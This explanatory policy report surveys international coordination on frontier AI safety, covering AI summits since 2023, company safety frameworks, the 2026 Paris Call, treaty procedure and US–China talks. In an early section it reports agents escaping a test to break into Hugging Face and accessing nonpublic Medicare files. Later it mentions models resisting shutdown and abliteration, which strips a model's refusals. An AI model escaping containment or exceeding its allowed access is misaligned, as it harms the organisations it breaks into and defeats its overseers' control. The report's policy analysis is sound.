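# What international coordination on frontier AI safety can deliver, and how soon

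## What counts as international coordination on frontier AI, and what counts as a result?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. These models handle a wide range of tasks, from writing software to summarising medical research, whereas older AI programs did a single job. International coordination on frontier AI is the effort by governments, companies and the United Nations (UN) to agree on rules, tests, warning channels and institutions for these models. The UN's members held their first dedicated meeting on AI governance in July 2026, according to the European Union's statement to that meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

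The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society (CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, 2026). Loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, counts as a malfunction.

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI belong to the American industry, and DeepSeek and Alibaba to the Chinese. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) describes the two countries as dominant in models, applications and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute below 5%. So nearly 200 states may want a say over models that come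 mostly from two of them, and this imbalance affects every instrument described below.

### Why states coordinate, and why they refuse

An AI model can cause harm in a country that had no part in building it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that both incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. An Australian law on AI products for sale would probably not have covered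 the Medicare case, because the agent was not for sale. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he backs international safeguards because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

National measures can also affect users in other countries. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after someone reported a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reported.

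Countries also fear falling behind. Suppose one country requires three months of testing before release and its rival requires none. The first country's developers lose three months, while people everywhere share the benefit of their safer models. Both countries might prefer that everyone tests rather than no one, but each would still gain by skipping the tests while the other runs them. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have this sort of "race to the bottom" in mind when they call for industry-led standards alongside government oversight. A common rule removes the advantage of skipping tests only if it covers all the serious competitors and they can tell whether the others comply.

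The same fear leads governments to refuse to coordinate. A White House official said that Washington would press the G20, the group of large economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that China's leaders had signalled concern about safety but put innovation and economic growth first.

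Developing countries have had a different objection. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on negotiating the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some of them suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them the technology. They had in mind the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. Dwan thinks agreement on safety has since grown. Meanwhile, China has courted these countries with its own body, WAICO, which is headquartered in Shanghai and has 29 founding signatories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as an initiative for infrastructure and capacity, so it addresses the demand for access more than the worry about safety.

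Rivals can talk without trusting each other. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of its unofficial US–China dialogue to mutual interest, since both governments recognise that AI could raise the risk of unintended escalation.

### The ladder of instruments

The table runs from the weakest instrument to the strongest in legal force.

| Instrument | Who must consent | What it can change |
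|---|---|---|
| Declaration: a text that states shared aims and creates no legal duty | The leaders or ministers who sign | The agenda and vocabulary of later talks |
| Voluntary commitment: a specific promise that no law or treaty enforces | The company or state that makes it | That party's conduct, for as long as it keeps its word |
| Technical cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models | The institutes and their governments; developers too, where no law compels access | Test methods, and what governments know about a model |
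| Incident channel: an agreed line for warning another government of a serious AI incident | The governments at each end | How fast a government learns of an incident |
| Common standard | Members of the standards body, then the regulators or buyers who adopt it | What a developer must do before it can call a model tested or secure |
| Binding treaty | Each state that joins, usually with its parliament | Legal duties of those states and, through national law, of their companies |
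| Institution with powers of inspection | Member states, which must also let inspectors in | The chance that others detect a breach |

A commitment's practical effect may not match its legal force. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested giving independent evaluators employee-like access to AI companies. If a company promised this and kept its promise, that could change more than a treaty its home country never joined, but the company could also stop.

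Leaders often use a weaker instrument to ask for a stronger one. For example, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in September. In it, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared incident reports, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They also asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement) and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to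 Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The call itself set up no agency, specified no thresholds and started no testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) makes clear. The United States and China did not sign at launch, though the list stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from November, likewise begins with a "common responsibility" to build safe AI. The AI summits since 2023 have mostly relied on texts of this kind.

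An international document's title is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only states aspirations. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a document is binding if the parties intended it to create legal rights and duties.

Technical cooperation on evaluating models, the middle of the ladder, gets less attention from leaders and more from officials. Singapore's AI Safety Institute helps develop evaluation tools and common practices. Britain wants its own institute to help other countries evaluate models independently of the companies that made them, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. This work can start quickly because it needs no ratification, but an institute can test only what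 it can access with a developer's permission or under the law.

Standards bodies are similarly limited, because they can turn a principle into a technical requirement but rely on others to penalize violations. National governments impose penalties unevenly. Biometric Update contrasts a voluntary federal process in the United States with binding duties under California law and the European Union's AI Act. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to make risk-management practices legally required, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* (2026).

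### The stages of a treaty

A binding agreement between many states usually passes through seven stages. The United Nations Treaty Collection defines the formal ones, from adoption to entry into force.

1. Mandate: states decide to open talks and settle what the talks are about.
2. Negotiation: delegates draft the text and bargain over its wording.
3. Adoption: the negotiating states fix the final text. At a conference that states convene for the purpose, two thirds of those present and voting can do this, unless the same majority picks another rule. Adoption alone binds nobody.
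4. Signature: a government signals that it means to go on. Where the treaty requires ratification, a signatory is not yet under the treaty's duties, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains.
5. Ratification: the state gives its binding consent. The gap after signature leaves time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.
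6. Entry into force: the treaty begins to bind the states that have consented, usually after a set number of ratifications.
7. Working enforcement: regulators have the laws, staff and access to make companies comply, and any inspectors have begun work. Treaty law has no formal term for this stage, and a treaty can be in force for years without reaching it.

The process can be slow. The Vienna Convention, which codifies these rules, was adopted in 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980.

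Drafters can shorten the time before an agreement takes effect, especially if it is bilateral. Two governments can bind themselves by signature alone or by an exchange of notes, which states sometimes choose for speed or to avoid legislative approval. Parties can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

Drafters of a frontier AI treaty face a harder choice over the entry-into-force clause, which may require particular states to ratify before the treaty takes effect. If they name the United States and China, either one can keep the treaty from ever taking effect by not ratifying. If they name neither, the treaty may take effect promptly among states with no frontier developer to regulate.

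### Consensus rules

Many international forums decide by consensus instead of the two-thirds vote, so a text passes only if no state objects. One example is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on especially inhumane weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The CCW's November 2026 conference in Geneva concerns autonomous weapons rather than frontier models, but it shows how the consensus rule works on an AI question.

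A clear majority arrived wanting to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed over the week. By Thursday evening delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and overnight it became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By half past three the draft called for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the instrument's legal status was unsettled. In terms of the seven stages, a week of talks among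 128 parties had not produced a mandate.

Accounts differ on the role the United States played. Løvold says the United States and Russia weakened the text together. According to the Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Russia was obstructive, while American delegates hesitated over a binding protocol but looked for a compromise.

States that cannot reach consensus in one forum can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. But no voting rule can bind a state that refuses to ratify. A majority that leaves the forum can adopt the text it wants, but it may lose the countries whose conduct it most wanted to change. For frontier AI that would be a serious loss, given where its developers are based.

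In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) compared two databases of international regimes, meaning sets of agreed rules and the bodies that run them, and found that regimes attained their goals fairly often even under consensus or unanimity. But their data cover only regimes that already rest on binding agreements. Talks that never produced an agreed text were not in the sample, so the finding is little evidence of how hard it is to reach an agreement in the first place.

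### Output, outcome and impact

Research on international regimes separates three things that a politician may call a result. An output is an agreed text or a new institution, an outcome is a change in behaviour, and an impact is a change in the problem itself, which for frontier AI means lower risk.

In a hypothetical agreement, twelve governments promise that developers on their territory will report every serious AI incident within 72 hours. The signed promise is an output. If reporting then rises from 5 to 30 of every 40 serious incidents, that increase is an outcome. If other developers read the reports and close the same security holes before their own agents find them, and harmful incidents become rarer, the promise has had an impact.

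Either step can fail. Governments may never agree on what "serious" means, so that developers go on as before, or the reports may arrive on time and nobody acts on them. The count of known incidents also misleads, because a successful scheme would at first raise it. In practice, nobody has the figure of 40, because unreported incidents are hard to count.

Even a real change in behaviour may have another cause. If a national law already required the reports, the international promise might have had little effect. Researchers therefore compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. Breitmeier and colleagues cite 80 instances in which states met or exceeded a regime's requirements. The regime had a large causal effect on behaviour in 52 of them, so compliance alone does not show that a regime had such an effect. They also found regimes less effective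 at solving problems than at attaining their stated goals.

One of their two databases shows roughly how much the type of problem matters. The odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one when a capable regime faced a well-understood problem without strong conflicts of interest. They were one to eight when a weak regime faced a highly uncertain and "malign" problem, meaning one that sets members' interests against each other. These odds come from a few dozen cases, mostly environmental, and are not a forecast for AI. Still, frontier AI currently looks more like the unfavourable case, with competing developers, disputed risks and institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

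### Two time frames

The short term runs from now to the end of 2027, and the medium term from 2028 to the end of 2031. Several political dates fall in the short term. The UN plans another Global Dialogue for May 2027, and Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester" accord on human control of AI, which so far is only a British proposal. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported in November 2026 that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by 2027. The CCW's 2028 target for its instrument on autonomous weapons falls in the medium term.

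The timing also depends on the kind of result. If the twelve governments in the invented case signed in mid-2027, they would have their output in the short term. A fair comparison of reporting before and after would need a year or two of records, and evidence of fewer harmful incidents would probably take longer.

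## What have the AI summits delivered since 2023?

Britain hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. The series has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Each host chooses the theme, invites the guests and drafts a closing text, and nobody is responsible for checking whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at the previous summit. The G7 meeting at Evian in June 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026 fell outside the series but brought together many of the same people.

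### Bletchley Park and the scientific report

According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that the risks of advanced AI were urgent and that countries should manage them together. Apart from a plan to meet again, the text set no dates.

Two side agreements had more practical effect. In one, governments asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. A new version has come out before every summit since Bletchley. The interim version appeared in May 2024, just before Seoul; the first full edition in January 2025, before Paris; and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi. It helped that Britain provided the staff and that governments could comment on drafts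 but not veto the wording.

The report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, though. *Frente a los riesgos, volver a poner la seguridad*, a TV BUS piece by campaigners, criticizes the Paris summit, held two weeks after the report's first full edition, for ending without substantial safety commitments.

In the other side agreement, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release. They didn't specify how many models, or how long before release. The British and American AI safety institutes later tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model jointly, with both companies' consent, before the models' releases in late 2024.

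### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two government texts and one from companies. CSIS counts only 11 signatories to the leaders' declaration, including the European Union. In the ministers' statement, 27 countries and the European Union planned to develop proposals on when a model's risks become severe, in time for the next summit in Paris. China took part in the talks but did not sign that statement. No shared thresholds followed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that there were still no shared risk limits in November 2026.

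The companies' text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is the most specific promise of the whole series. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. The 20 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with Zhipu AI from China. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before and after release;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless it was adequately reduced;
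- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if it couldn't;
- publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit of February 2025.

For example, a company might decide that a model crosses a threshold if it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company's framework would list the safeguards that model needs, such as filters on its answers and better protection against theft. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

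That last promise is weaker than it sounds, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. A company could comply by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

### Did the companies keep the Seoul commitments?

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in March 2025, about a month after the deadline. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, so 60% of the 20 signatories had done what they promised. The other eight included Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI.

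Some of the 12 would have had a framework anyway. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. The deadline probably mattered more for the others. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first eleven days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline.

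xAI's document was a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would finish a revised version within three months, missed that date, and published one in August 2025. A simple count of frameworks misses this sort of thing.

Reviewers who assessed quality gave companies low grades. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated no company's risk management better than "weak" in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and the three Chinese developers grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on its plans for preventing a catastrophic loss of control. Both organisations want companies to do more than the Seoul text required, so a low grade doesn't prove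 that a company broke its commitments.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to prove that a company has broken the Seoul commitments. Google released the model in March 2025 and published the first safety document on it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The companies had promised public transparency without saying how soon after a release they would provide it, and no independent body had the authority to settle the dispute.

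There is better evidence that frameworks can change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks two months later. But both companies had written frameworks before the Seoul summit, so not much of the credit belongs to the summit.

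#### Loosening and tightening

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist being shut down.

Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 introduced regular risk reports and safety roadmaps. But Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

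Anthropic and OpenAI both made their caution depend on what rivals do, which is the race problem described earlier. The changes also weaken the most demanding Seoul promise, which was to hold a model back.

Some of the less demanding promises have since become law. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for violations. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law depends on an international agreement, but lawmakers had published frameworks to work from, and companies could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. This may be the most durable effect of the Seoul summit, although nobody can say how much later the laws would have come without it.

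### Paris, New Delhi and Evian

By the time the companies' frameworks were due, governments had become less interested in them. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to investment and public benefits. In the closing statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, governments commended the two earlier summits but only "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They did not record which companies had met that week's deadline for frameworks. They promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information, again without setting dates.

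Dozens of countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation would deter innovation, DW (2025) reported. According to CSIS, American officials also disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. Britain's spokesperson, by contrast, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. The vaguer text attracted more signatures than Seoul's declaration but lost the United States, which has the most frontier developers, and Britain, which had started the summit series.

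India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was much larger, with nearly 300,000 participants. NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit* reports that the resulting Delhi Declaration emphasised safety, regulation, inclusion and the leadership of developing countries. Bernard Maissen, the Swiss official responsible for communications policy, thought it mattered that a country in the Global South had hosted the summit for the first time. That is a gain if the aim is to give more countries a say, but NDTV reports no deadlines or specific duties for developers. Before the summit began, the campaigners published by TV BUS had objected that its programme treated regulation as a brake on innovation.

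Separately, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 under Japan's presidency, known as the Hiroshima process. TV BUS's *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!*, another opinion piece, describes what followed. In 2024, Italy asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to take the process forward. A year later in Canada, the leaders talked mainly about trust as a way to reassure customers. On 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers said they wanted safe AI and faster innovation and adoption. They also welcomed a few more companies to the Hiroshima process, which the piece takes as a sign that they had no real progress to report.

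Then, on 17 June, political leaders met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a follow-up meeting on 9 November, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That meeting is the clearest result of the Evian summit so far.

### Who signed the Paris Call?

About 50 people took part in the November meeting, in Paris or by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI. The meeting produced a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

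Reports of who signed it differ because the list changed overnight. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada on 9 November names six countries and ten companies, as does Stanciuc's article. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, names nine of each:

- Countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
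- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Canadian list of signatories adds Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and the Japanese company Sakana AI to the Dutch one. It also names four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The declaration is open to new signatories, so the list may change again.

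The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Only five of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul also signed the Paris Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI were among those that did not.

The French presidency called the Paris Call the first declaration to combine commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response, ABC Color reported. That overstates its novelty, since 20 companies had already signed commitments in Seoul. The Paris Call is new in that heads of government and chief executives signed the same text.

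### The Paris Call, clause by clause

Governments, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would build on existing frameworks and focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories expect the international network of AI safety institutes to help make results comparable. They don't say who will write the framework or when. They also set no level of risk at which a developer would have to hold a model back, so two companies could get the same alarming result on the same test and make different decisions.

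The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. The repository "could" include testing tools, risk assessments and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This is one of the more achievable promises, since much of the material already exists. But no organisation is responsible for running the repository, and the text doesn't define "sensitive", so a developer could leave out the findings that outsiders most want to see.

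The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This adds little in countries with no such standards, and elsewhere companies mostly have to comply already.

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. Companies currently decide how much access to give evaluators, and one that gives little could argue that it already complies. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* describes the underlying dispute: researchers want deep access to models, while companies worry about exposing weaknesses and sensitive data.

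**Shutdown mechanisms.** Developers commit to building ways to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is the firmest promise in the text, and it covers the period before release, which many product rules miss. Diario Huarpe points out that no international authority could order a shutdown, and that stopping a system spread across many servers is difficult. The promise is also limited to models within the developers' control. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy that the company can't switch off. Developers acknowledge the related problem of abliteration, a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but make no specific promise about it.

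Governments recognise the need for liability laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. ABC Color reported this as a commitment to clarify responsibilities, but the wording is weaker.

**Incident reporting.** All parties commit in general terms to share information and build early warning systems. In the detailed provisions, they only recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents. They would then explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". There is no reporting deadline, reporting form or office to receive reports. Diario Huarpe describes an international incident register that works like an aircraft's black box, which goes well beyond these commitments.

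**Whistleblower channels.** Governments commit to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. Any government can do this alone, and outsiders could easily check whether it has. The channels would be of little use without legal protections, because employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may stay quiet.

Macron said he had secured commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, incident alerts and accountability, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). He broadly had, but the signatories set no dates for the commitments and no penalty for breaking them. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out the same omissions in the French presidency's announcement.

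In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories list verification among the areas where they urgently want results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. None of the commitments that follow sets up a way to verify anything.

### Is a voluntary text worth having?

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Paris Call lacks teeth. The group had helped organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, so a declaration without shared limits was bound to disappoint it. The record since Seoul supports its complaint, because the companies that loosened their frameworks faced no penalty under the commitments.

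The Paris Call is also less demanding of developers than the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which some of the same governments had backed seven weeks earlier. Backers of the earlier call wanted mandatory testing and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Paris Call, which companies also signed, does not use the word "mandatory". Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were among the governments that supported both.

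The signatories argue for a voluntary text because no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone, so the people who build the models have to be part of the solution. They present the Call as a foundation for common standards and a clear, predictable framework for companies. A voluntary text also avoids the wait for parliaments to ratify it and lets governments take different approaches to oversight. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could oversee models differently while still cooperating on risk assessment, Libnanews reported.

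The soft wording can't be blamed on the companies alone. Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September for common standards and rapid incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and also wanted systems for states to verify one another's conduct. Both requests go further than the Paris Call. But asking for strong rules that bind everyone is easier than accepting strict duties that Google, Meta and xAI would escape.

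At the same UN meeting, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and said cooperation should focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The United States didn't sign the Paris Call, even though it creates no regulator and consists largely of sharing practices.

### The next summit

Geneva will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside the UN's annual AI for Good conference. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) gives the summit's two priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, safe use of AI. Switzerland also wants to set up stable processes for international dialogue, which the series has lacked. The government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work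 and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Geneva summit, seven months after the Paris Call, would be a natural place to ask the Call's signatories what they have done, though the Call does not require them to answer.

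### Which promises were kept?

| Meeting | Promise | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | A scientific report on advanced AI | The next summit | Kept: interim report in May 2024, full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Governments help test models before release | None | Partly kept, with developers' consent |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Paris summit, February 2025 | No shared thresholds by November 2026 |
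| Seoul, 2024 | Companies publish safety frameworks | Paris summit, February 2025 | 12 of 20 by March 2025 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Companies hold back models whose risks they can't reduce enough | None | Hard to check; Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause in 2026 |
| Paris, 2025 | Continued work on transparency and reliable information | None | Too vague to judge |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Broad aims on safety, regulation and inclusion | None reported | Too vague to judge |
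| Evian, 2026 | Talks between leaders and AI companies | None | Follow-up meeting in November 2026 |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Common evaluations, a repository, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting and whistleblower channels | None | Too early to judge |

The most successful promises were to publish a document by a known date, which one person or company could do without waiting for anyone else. Ministers also had a deadline for shared thresholds, but they failed to produce them because they first had to agree with one another. Promises to hold back a model are the most likely to be broken, because a company that holds its model back may lose business to a rival that doesn't.

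Given that record, the most likely results of the Paris Call by the end of 2027 are more disclosure by the companies that signed, some published test results and perhaps whistleblower channels in a few countries. A common evaluation framework with agreed limits is much less likely, because it needs the sort of agreement ministers failed to reach after Seoul.

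## What can the United States and China agree on in the near term?

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, but ten days after its launch their presidents discussed AI safety in Shenzhen. No agreement on how companies build frontier models can go much further than these two governments will accept. Other countries can set conditions for selling a model in their markets, as the European Union does, but they have no authority over a training run in California or Hangzhou. Each government can also cite the other as a reason to refuse an agreement. Donald Trump told reporters on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

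In a 2023 study of how countries might agree to regulate AI training, Oliver Guest argued that nothing could compel the United States and China to join an agreement they thought was against their interests. If they did see a benefit, he expected them to make the agreement themselves. He doubted that China would want a deal that left out American allies able to build advanced AI, such as Britain. He thought the most promising route was for the United States and its allies to agree informally first and then negotiate a treaty with China.

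### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The talks began under Joe Biden, who agreed with Xi Jinping in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

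In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement had no legal force and no means of verification, but both governments published it.

At the first of their three meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI. They did so even though Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had earlier accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement four days after the visit.

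Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit. The Americans emphasized deals, and the Chinese a doctrine of "strategic stability", which the two sides understood differently. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

In September, officials discussed AI again during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel at the talks. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced in writing the channel and a regular dialogue.

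On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. After returning home, Bessent reported an understanding on military AI.

### Comparing the two accounts

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status in late November 2026 |
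|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November | AI dialogue on risks and benefits, next round in November | Agreed in writing; no public confirmation of the November round |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents | Agreed in writing; no public sign that it is working |
| Testing practices | Bessent expects an exchange | No matching announcement reported | An expectation |
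| Military decisions | Humans always involved | AI always under human control, with no specific mention of the military | Spoken statements only |
| Wider safety rules | "Joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks | No content announced |

The September accounts differ mainly over vocabulary. The presidents agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to the White House fact sheet reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* shows that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to write "artificial intelligence" itself. Trump uses the two terms for the same thing, so the difference has no practical effect yet, but it would matter if lawyers had to define which incidents the channel covers.

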